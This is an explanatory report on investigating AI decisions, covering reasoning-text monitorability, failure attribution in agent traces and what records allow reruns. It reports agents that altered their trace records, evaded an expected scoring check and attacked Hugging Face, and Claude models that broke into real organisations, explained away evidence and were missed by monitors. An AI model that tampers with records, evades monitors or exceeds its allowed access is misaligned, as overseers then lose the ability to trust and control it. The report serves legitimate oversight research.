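Even so, investigators are usually much better off with the reasoning text than without it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking reasoning text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists problems that people have found by reading reasoning text, including models cheating to earn a reward or pretending to share their trainers' aims.

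The text can also be expected to be informative on hard problems. A standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it writes something down. To go further, it has to write an intermediate result and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, therefore describes the text as working memory and argues that hard enough tasks require it. Assessing a loan application with four figures probably doesn't. The bank's model could reach a refusal before writing anything, so its two sentences of reasoning deserve less trust than the written steps of a long proof.

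The text is therefore most useful to the bank as a lead. It suggests that the debts and the missed payment mattered, which is a better starting point than four figures and a score, and someone with access to the model can check this by changing the debts. The text also records what the model wrote before it answered, which can matter in itself, for instance if it mentions the applicant's religion. But religion may have influenced the answer even if the text doesn't mention it.

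### Less on the page

Reasoning text seems to be getting less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that would contribute to this, how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what its reasoning text contains. The first improves as models get better at predicting ordinary text in the initial stage of training, and with some design changes. The second can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

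draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post, collects further evidence for the first trend. It also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs its input through the same layers repeatedly. If so, the model can take more steps before it has to write anything, which weakens the argument from working memory. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve maths problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's own documentation for Astra, quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, acknowledges that its reasoning text contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

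Developers can influence how much a model's written reasoning reveals. OpenAI tries not to grade reasoning text during reinforcement learning, because enough pressure of that kind would probably make the text less revealing. It found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, though it saw no clear harm. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning text had become less useful for monitoring after other training, and it improved all three. This is encouraging for monitoring, which aims to catch bad behaviour. An explanation needs more, because a text such as "I am going to refuse this application" can predict an output perfectly without giving any reason for it.

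Even the full text of a model's reasoning can be hard to understand. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has studied models in training whose reasoning texts use words such as "illusions" and "vantage" in odd ways. Schoen estimates that the meaning is too vague to determine about two-thirds of the time, according to Techno 之王 (2026) in *人类，越来越难理解AI*.

Often nobody outside the company has the full reasoning text. Some services show only a summary, so some customers' logs store only the summary. A related experiment gives some idea of what this could lose. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. A summary might keep the mention of the hint or omit it. A summary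 also can't replace the original text in the kind of test that Macar and colleagues ran, because researchers have to cut and resample the sentences from which the model produced its answer.

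## How well do investigators find causes by reading agents' logs?

A model that decides on a loan in a single step leaves one log entry, perhaps with some reasoning text. An agent may leave thousands, because it searches the web, opens files and runs programs, and each result affects what it does next. Many systems also combine several agents that pass work to each other. An execution trace records every step in order, with its inputs, outputs and tool calls. If the system fails, investigators have to work out from the trace which component caused the failure and at which step, a task researchers call failure attribution.

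### The step that decided the outcome

Suppose the bank hands its loan applications to a team of agents. The team refuses an applicant who earns 41,000 euros and should have got the loan. The trace looks like this:

| Step | Component | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search agent | Misspells the employer's name and finds nothing |
| 2 | Search agent | Corrects the spelling and confirms the job |
| 3 | Document agent | Misreads the income on a payslip as 31,000 euros |
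| 4 | Checking agent | Approves the figure without comparing it with the tax return, which is its job |
| 5 | Decision agent | Refuses the loan because 31,000 euros is too low |

The first visible mistake, the misspelled name, did no harm. The refusal appears at step 5, where the decision agent applied the bank's rule correctly to a wrong number. The failure comes from steps 3 and 4, and which of them counts as the decisive step depends on which researchers' definition is used.

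Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use a counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now imagine replacing the mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$ with a correct action and letting the later steps adjust. If the altered run, $\tau^{(i,t)}$, succeeds, the mistake was decisive:

$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)$$

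This value is 1 for a decisive mistake and 0 for any other. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they choose the earliest. Here that is step 3, because reading the payslip correctly would have led to an approval.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. They treat a run as recoverable while a later component still has the job of catching the mistake, so they would blame the checking agent at step 4.

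Both answers are reasonable, but an engineer would repair different things depending on which one they accepted. The choice also affects how to read the accuracy figures that follow, which measure how often a method agrees with human annotators who followed one of these conventions.

### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution, from 184 failures by 127 systems. One of the systems, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed team of five agents. A program assembled each of the other teams for a single question. The questions came from existing tests of practical tasks, such as finding information on the web.

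Three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. When an agent had failed to find something online, for instance, they had to visit the same websites to check whether it was there. They marked between 15% and 30% of their annotations as uncertain and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then had language models do the same job in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read the log in order and stopped at the first step it labelled a mistake. The third was a binary search, in which the model picked which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step. On Magentic-One, no method found the step more than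 8.77% of the time. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest, were also too inaccurate to be useful.

Stopping at the first apparent mistake found the exact step more often than the other two methods did. This suggests that the other two were poor, because it is an odd way to look for a decisive mistake. In the loan example, it would probably pick the misspelling.

Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not everything it had received. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 cases and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone. In the loan example, if the trace omits inputs, nobody can tell whether the checking agent ignored the tax return or never received it. If it never received it, the fault lies with whatever should have passed it on.

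### What complete traces add

To measure how much the missing information matters, Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark with complete traces. They collected 380 runs from three systems, and 220 of those runs failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85 of the failures, and Magentic-One produced 91. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components.

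Software placed between the agents and their language models captured every request and reply, so the agents did not have to change. For each step, the trace records the component's full input, its output and any tool results. It also includes metadata about the whole run, such as each agent's instructions and the system's design. Each trace comes with a working copy of the system, so an investigator can run it again.

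The annotators first worked independently. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, so even with complete traces, experts disagreed about the step more than a third as much as people guessing would have. They later reached a consensus on the uncertain cases. Some of a method's "errors" on this benchmark may therefore be answers that one of the experts would have given too.

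The best method that used only the trace was an AI agent that could search the trace and retrieve any part of it. When the agent was also given the correct answer to the failed task, it named the right component in 65.9% of failures and the exact step in 30.3%. Without that answer, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. A developer testing a system on known problems will often have the correct answer, but someone investigating a failure in real use may not.

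The researchers then removed parts of the trace:

| What the investigating agent could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

Complete traces improve accuracy on the step by 76%, according to the paper. This is a relative gain, from about 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. That is a large improvement from better record-keeping alone, but the agent with the complete trace still picked the wrong step in about seven failures out of ten. The component is easier to identify, and missing records matter less for it, so a reader can often guess from the outputs which part of a system went wrong without being able to tell when.

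Running the system again helped a little more. In this version, the investigating agent picked suspicious steps, restarted the run from them with something changed, and checked what happened. It identified the correct step in 33.3% of failures, up from 30.3% (73 failures instead of 67). These reruns mostly replayed a single step, so more thorough ones might do better.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The investigating agent found the decisive step 52% of the time when it fell in the last third of a run, but only 8% of the time when it fell in the first third. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, often when the planning component divided up the task badly. Such a mistake may have no visible effect until another agent fails much later, and the later failure attracts attention instead.

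Some investigators have far less evidence than this. An agent's answer may end up in an email or a report without its trace or even the name of the agent that wrote it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Only the Final Text Survives* that existing attribution methods then stop working. They propose giving each agent a secret key that slightly alters its choice of words, so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote which passage. This would identify the document agent as the source of a wrong income, but would not show what the agent had read.

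### Results from late 2026

The language models in these tests are now old, and newer methods do much better on some benchmarks. In *RecordRoute*, for example, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small model on failures for which people have already identified the decisive step. The model compares the wording of the steps in each failed run and learns to rank the decisive one above the rest. On Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 6,257 failures, it found the exact step 90.86% of the time.

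Researchers created the failures in Who&When Pro by inserting mistakes into runs. Annotators cannot disagree about where an inserted mistake is, because its location is known, but it may stand out in ways that an ordinary mistake does not. The paper provides some evidence for this. When Duan and colleagues masked the words that carried most of the meaning, the method still found the right step 86.75% of the time, so it can hardly have depended on understanding what went wrong. When they tested it on agent systems absent from its training data, accuracy fell to 49.03%, about the same as always choosing the last step.

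RecordRoute did much worse on failures that occurred naturally. It found the exact step in 27.06% of the TraceElephant failures and 37.46% of a set of 126 from another benchmark, CatchBench. The TraceElephant figure is not comparable with the earlier 30.3%, because RecordRoute read only outputs and tool results, and only up to 800 characters of each step. The 17% that the investigating agent achieved without inputs or metadata is a closer comparison, although RecordRoute had trained on other failures from the same benchmark. On CatchBench, the right step was among RecordRoute's top three choices 77.78% of the time, which would save a human investigator a lot of reading.

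For comparison, Duan and colleagues used fairly small open language models, none newer than 2024. A frontier model from late 2026 might do far better than any of these figures if it had complete traces and could rerun the system.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Benchmarks test how well investigators can find where a run went wrong. After a serious incident, people also want to know what the agents were trying to achieve. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research to examine the records at its offices for a total of six days.

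METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 execution traces with complete reasoning text, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents, who were meant to work in isolation, had left for each other on an improvised message board. From these records, they established that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. To check how complete the traces were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the step in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

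The traces were not entirely reliable, however, because some agents had found a way to make a trace show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the trace shows a command that should have printed a particular word, but the output is a different word. METR found substitutions in at least 96 traces, about 7% of the total. All of them were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler substitutions.

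The Decoder, reporting on OpenAI's July disclosure, wrote that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded instead that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the exercises were scored. The evidence for this is quite good. Each exercise asked an agent to obtain a secret text, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Many of the exercises were impossible. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises, so they did not need to steal them. But their reasoning texts and messages show that they expected the scorer to read their traces and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They organised large projects to get around this check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of them.

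As far as the investigators could tell, the check did not exist. OpenAI had not included it in its version of the test, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. The attack would have been very hard to understand from a record of the agents' actions alone, because they already had the flags they had been asked for. The explanation depends on their mistaken expectation of a check, which only their messages and reasoning texts reveal.

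There is a reason to give these agents' reasoning text some weight, although such text can be misleading. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in altering that of their reasoning. METR is unsure why. Perhaps the agents did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning. If so, they are less likely to have written it to impress the scorer, though it could still omit things that influenced them.

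It is less clear why so many agents joined in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. In their reasoning texts, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and described it as useful to the other agents. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain their willingness. The investigators did not pursue this because the agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

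The investigators also said they had read little of the material themselves. They used AI agents for most of the analysis, which cost about $400,000 and produced well over a thousand pages. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of traces that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. For these reasons, METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

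### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic had its own incidents in the same period, and its investigators, unlike METR's, had access to the models involved. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

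Anthropic initially treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The models' reasoning texts repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, so the company concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

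By then, the company had searched about 481 million traces and confirmed a fourth incident, which its original search of 141,000 had missed. It had also studied the first three in more detail. Besides reading the traces, the investigators stopped them at various points to question the model, examined its internal states, and edited the traces to see whether the model would act differently.

The investigators were mainly concerned with Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. They showed each result that the model had received from its tools, without the rest of the trace, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but during the task it nearly always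 explained it away or ignored it.

If the model had gone ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger evidence to the contrary should have made it stop. The investigators therefore returned to the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package and added signs that the systems were real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model carried on about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. This result is strong evidence against the July explanation.

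The belief did have some effect, though. When the results included an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of the continuations it looked for a simulated alternative. Momentum also seems to have mattered. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if three turns had passed since.

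Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. It found no evidence that the model knew it was misleading anyone. The internal evidence suggests the model may have been less sure than it sounded. In 44 of the 234 steps that mentioned a simulation, a tool that translates internal states into words produced text saying that something was real. But the tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic calls this part of the evidence weak.

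The stated reason was better supported for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. In its reasoning text, the model acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. If it went ahead for that reason, evidence about permission should have affected its behaviour more than evidence that the company existed. With the unedited trace, it acted against the company in about 69% of continuations. Adding a registration record for a business several years old left the figure at about 67%. Adding a notice forbidding access reduced it to about 23%, and in nearly all of those continuations the model only read pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

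In the remaining case, the trace makes a model look more careful than it is. An unreleased research model had broken into several systems when it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company outside the exercise and stopped attacking it. This outcome turned out to be rare when the investigators replayed that moment many times, with the model backing off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the continuations. Anyone reading the trace alone would probably conclude that the model stopped whenever it realised that a target was real. Recognition did matter, because the figure fell to zero when the investigators replaced the real name with an invented one.

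Anthropic also tested whether its automatic monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reads traces after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the investigators removed the reasoning text from the trace, it flagged about 50%, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real no longer affected the result. For the research model, the reasoning text helped instead, since the monitor detected the harm only when the model mentioned it there.

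These experiments also have weaknesses. The edited traces still contained all the earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged the model to continue, and other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic says it still trusts reasoning text and answers to questions more than reruns or internal states because researchers have more experience interpreting them, which is a little surprising after the July mistake. Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the models' training and did not find a single cause.

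### Testing a motive

A complete and accurate trace can establish the order of events, what input each agent had and what it wrote before it acted. This can rule out some explanations. For example, the agents at OpenAI could already produce the flags when they attacked Hugging Face, so a wish to obtain the flags does not explain the attack.

A positive claim about motive also implies that the agents would have acted differently if their goal or beliefs had been different. If METR is right, agents who knew that the scorer checked only the flag would have submitted it and left Hugging Face alone. Someone could test this by changing one line in the agents' instructions. But after the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents, and even its own researchers cannot use it.

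Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident and ran its own models in it. None of the production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating attacked in 38% of runs. This makes it more plausible that similar training contributed to the real attack, but it does not show that OpenAI's model had such training or attacked for the same reason.

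## What must be kept so that a decision can be run again?

Anthropic could correct its first explanation of the break-ins because it still had the models and could restart them partway through their traces. To let anyone repeat its simple loan model's calculation years later, the bank needs to keep only the weights, the applicant's four figures, the script that prepares them and the cut-off for approval.

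A team of agents needs much more, because a change in anything the agents read can change what they do. Suppose the bank wants to rerun the application in which the document agent misread an income of 41,000 euros as 31,000:

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | A newer model may read the payslip correctly, which hides the fault |
| System prompt | Someone may have changed the agents' standing instructions since |
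| Full context | An agent may lack an earlier message that influenced it |
| Retrieved documents | The employer's web page may have changed or disappeared |
| Tool results | The credit agency may return a newer payment history |
| File-system state | The checking agent may find a tax return that was not in the folder on the day |
| Sampling settings and random draws | The model may choose different words by chance |
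| Serving stack | Small rounding differences may tip a close choice the other way |

The bank also needs the ordinary code that assembles the prompts and passes results from one agent to the next.

### Playback and rerun

People use the word "replay" for two procedures. One is a playback, in which software supplies the stored output of each step without running any model, and the other is a rerun, in which the model computes its output again.

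*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that can do either at each step. It records every model call, tool call and routing decision that a developer has marked, with its input, output, model version and sampling settings. In tests on six small incidents with simulated models, recording added 23 millionths of a second and at most 1.44 KB per step. Playback reproduced each incident identically 20 times, which is unsurprising because the outputs came from storage. It would work even if the model no longer existed. For the same reason, playback can show that the decision agent received the figure 31,000, but not whether the document agent would misread the payslip again.

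Chronicle does not capture tool calls that run at the same time. For teams of agents, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a fuller "replay bundle" that also stores the order of events and how they depended on each other.

A stored step is a faithful substitute only if its output depended solely on the recorded input. Steps that read a clock or a database don't meet this condition. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured the effect of one hidden influence, the random number generator. They took 71 failed runs of an agent that operated simulated phone and music apps, and reran its recorded code in a fresh copy of the apps. A replay passed if it twice produced the same printed output, database changes and test verdict. With the declared settings, 42 of the 71 passed. When they also reset the generator before every step, 68 passed.

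Most of the difference was harmless. Many replays failed only because login tokens had a different expiry time. When the printed text did not have to match, 66 replays passed with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. Reports of successful replays should therefore state what had to match.

Even a replay that passes every check can have an undetected difference. In one case, Liu and Lu had two reconstructions with the same outputs and database rows, but their random generators were in different positions. When they made the same password-reset request in each, both apps gave the same response but stored different reset codes. An investigator who changed one thing and continued from that point might blame the change for a difference caused by the generator.

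### A version name is not a copy of the model

A model snapshot is a stored copy of a model's weights and settings at a given time. The "4.2" in the bank's log is a label, and it helps with a rerun only if somebody kept the snapshot it refers to. Customers who use a model over the internet usually have no copy. *NovaFabric* (2026), a guide to a recorder for agents, warns that the weights and routing behind such services change without notice, and calls running an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

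On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became excessively flattering. A log that recorded the model only as "GPT-4o" would not distinguish the versions before and after the update. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. The paper recommends that developers keep a change log for every version, covering the training data, feedback, learning methods and surrounding code. Investigators could use the change log to decide which changes to examine, but they would still need the old model to test them.

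*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator saves the conversations and the reported version names, but then learns that the provider has updated the model. Even if the new model behaves well, the regulator still doesn't know why the old one didn't, and if the provider has deleted the old model, nobody can run it to find out.

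One proposal is "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an output to the exact model, configuration, retrieved data and serving conditions that produced it. The record could include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. A regulator could use the record to detect a substituted model, but not to recover the original.

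### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model computes a score $z_i$ for every token it could write next. Software then converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A lower temperature gives the highest-scoring token a larger share of the probability, and at zero the software always picks that token. Even without the random draw, the same prompt often produces different answers in practice.

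Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. They diverged at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A small early difference like this can grow as the text continues.

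The underlying cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 after each addition and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result.

The order in which a server adds numbers changes because it processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. That size varies with how many other people are using the service, so an applicant's result could depend on how busy the server was, although no information passes from one request to another. Engineers often blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips (GPUs) for finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab ruled this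 out by repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and getting exactly the same result.

The lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

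LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the fix that same month. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring a repeatable answer could cut the whole batch's output by 56%. It suggests that this loss may be why people used deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification.

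By November 2026, the slowdown from deterministic serving had fallen sharply. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noted in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but serving software switches between kernels according to the batch. Their system fixes those choices in advance and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) instead hold the shape of the batch constant, so they can keep most or all of the standard kernels.

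Xin and colleagues also measured how server load affects a model's output. They gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero, under three levels of load. With standard software, the text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. If loan decisions behave similarly, a rerun would usually give the bank the same decision, though often with different reasoning text. Decisions on borderline applicants would be more likely to change than these averages suggest.

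The problem persists. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) checked 83 released kernels and confirmed that 19 gave results that depended on the batch. Detent's guarantee holds only for one model in one deployment with fixed settings. A different type or number of GPUs may change the result, so the bank needs a record of the hardware as well as the software.

### Mahale's four levels of record

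Mahale sets out twelve requirements, R1 to R12, for records that would let someone work out which step of an agent system caused a decision. They build up over four levels:

| Level | What the records allow | What they must contain |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitoring of the system as a whole | Technical documentation and the events that the provider chooses to log |
| L1 | Reconstruction of the steps behind one decision | R1: each step's identity and order; R2: its type; R3: its inputs and outputs; R4: a fixed rule for reading off the decision |
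| L2 | A rerun with one step changed and the other random draws kept | R5: keys for the random draws; R6: token probabilities; R7: the serving stack; R8: which tools are safe to run again; R9: the outside data that tools read |
| L3 | A finding that can withstand a challenge | R10: logs kept as long as the documentation; R11: a complete record across companies; R12: effects reported with their signs, and a count of undefined cases |

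Mahale thinks most monitoring tools already provide L1, and regards the move from L1 to L2 as the one that matters. Several requirements for L2 concern the outside world. If an agent can transfer money, a rerun might transfer it again, so the software must refuse to repeat that step and record the refusal. If the bank compares two versions of a step by rerunning an application with today's credit file, the applicant's situation differs as well as the step.

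Under R4, the rule that determines the outcome cannot use a model, because that model's variation would be mixed up with the effect under study. For a loan, the rule could check a fixed field for the word "refuse".

R12 deals with steps whose direct effect opposes their effect through later steps. For example, a search result might directly support an approval but also cause a later check to raise a flag. In one of Mahale's examples, a step has a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect through later steps of +0.40, for a total of +0.30. Dividing 0.40 by 0.30 would give the later steps a 133% share of the total effect, which makes no sense.

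R5, keyed randomness, is the requirement that Mahale most wants providers to adopt early. Above temperature zero, the software uses a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 to choose each token. If "refuse" has a probability of 0.6 and "approve" 0.4, the software writes "refuse" when $u$ is below 0.6 and "approve" otherwise.

An ordinary random generator produces these numbers in sequence. If someone corrects the payslip step and the document agent then writes three more tokens than before, every later step gets different numbers. The decision might change only because of the new draws. A keyed generator instead computes the randomness for each step from a fixed formula:

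$$u = g(\text{run}, \text{step}, \text{repetition})$$

The decision step then gets the same random draw in both runs, however much the earlier text has changed. Mahale calls this requirement "free at design time and impossible to add afterwards".

In the loan example, if the log records only that the model wrote "refuse", we know only that the draw was between 0 and 0.6. Suppose the corrected payslip lowers the probability of "refuse" to 0.5. The same draw would still lead to a refusal if it was below 0.5, but to an approval if it was between 0.5 and 0.6. The odds are five to one in favour of refusal, but nobody can tell from the log which outcome this applicant would have received. A stored seed for an ordinary random-number generator might help, if someone can reconstruct exactly how the software used the generator's numbers.

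Reusing a random draw may select a different token if the probabilities have changed. If a token near the start of the list gains probability, the ranges of all later tokens shift. Mahale compared artificial sets of probabilities that overlapped by 82%. Reusing the draw selected the same token between 0.4% and 63% of the time, with the lowest rates for large vocabularies. Maximal coupling achieved 82%, the highest rate possible, but it needs the full list of probabilities from both runs. This is the reason for R6, which Mahale considers the most demanding requirement. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, the list takes 200 KB for every token the model generates.

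No provider has tried to meet this specification, and Mahale's cost estimates are based on reasoning rather than measurement. The twelve requirements also don't expressly include keeping the model's weights, which the bank needs to rerun a model step.

### Who can reach the evidence, and how long it lasts

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what information would test each one. This includes activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about tools. They want every incident report to give the exact model version and, where these are not sensitive, details such as the temperature and random seed. They also want developers to keep further information that investigators can request, including complete logs and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, which for an online shop would include the contents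 of the basket. After a severe incident, investigators might also work with the model itself at the developer's offices.

All this depends on the developer's cooperation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun start instead from what an investigator can access. With white-box access, an investigator has the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer built the model. Grey-box access, which a company that rents a model usually has, covers the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool traces, but not the model's internals. With black-box access, an investigator sees only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour. Investigators often have a mixture of these.

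In the financial assistant case, the provider can link the bad advice to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspicious document in its database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can demonstrate a pattern of harmful advice but can't tell whether it came from the model or its inputs. The regulator could use Ezell and colleagues' list to decide what to request, but might not get it.

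Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. Activations, the numbers computed inside the network, disappear first, because the GPU may overwrite them within a single request. The full text that reached the model is next, followed by data on its way to or from tools and then the host computer's working memory. Logs last longer, if anyone kept them. Document databases, which people keep updating, and the agents' saved traces and memories last longer still. Weights and training data last longest.

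The evidence that lasts longest is often the best for finding a cause, but the provider usually holds it, and the people who first notice the harm may have only a few outputs. The ranking also assumes that the provider keeps the weights when it retires a model.

Logs can also be deleted quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what reports of attacks on agents should contain. The list includes every read from and write to an agent's memory, because an attacker may plant false information there gradually. They warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum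 for keeping logs could run out before anyone notices such an attack.

### Storing activations or recomputing them

Since activations disappear first, the bank might consider saving them all. Suppose its agents use a model with 70 billion weights, arranged in 80 layers, and each layer passes on a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes a number, storing one list per layer takes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ MB per token}$$

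or about 1.3 GB for 1,000 tokens. If an application and the agents' reasoning come to 2,000 tokens, 1,000 applications a month would fill 2.6 TB. A complete record would be larger still, because each layer computes many other numbers along the way.

The weights take $70 \text{ billion} \times 2 = 140$ GB, and the bank has to store them only once per version. The activations for about 107,000 tokens, or 53 applications, take the same amount of space. At four bytes per token, the text of a month's applications takes only 8 MB.

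It therefore takes much less storage to keep the weights and the text, and to recompute the activations only for the few decisions that anyone disputes. Xin and colleagues provide good evidence that recomputation can be exact. They had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with these dimensions, write 512 answers using random sampling with stored seeds. When they ran the same requests in different batches, all 512 answers matched bit for bit. The token probabilities also matched exactly when they fed the finished answers back through the model, so the activations behind them should match as well. Recomputation would also supply the token probabilities that Mahale's R6 requires, without storing the 200 KB per token.

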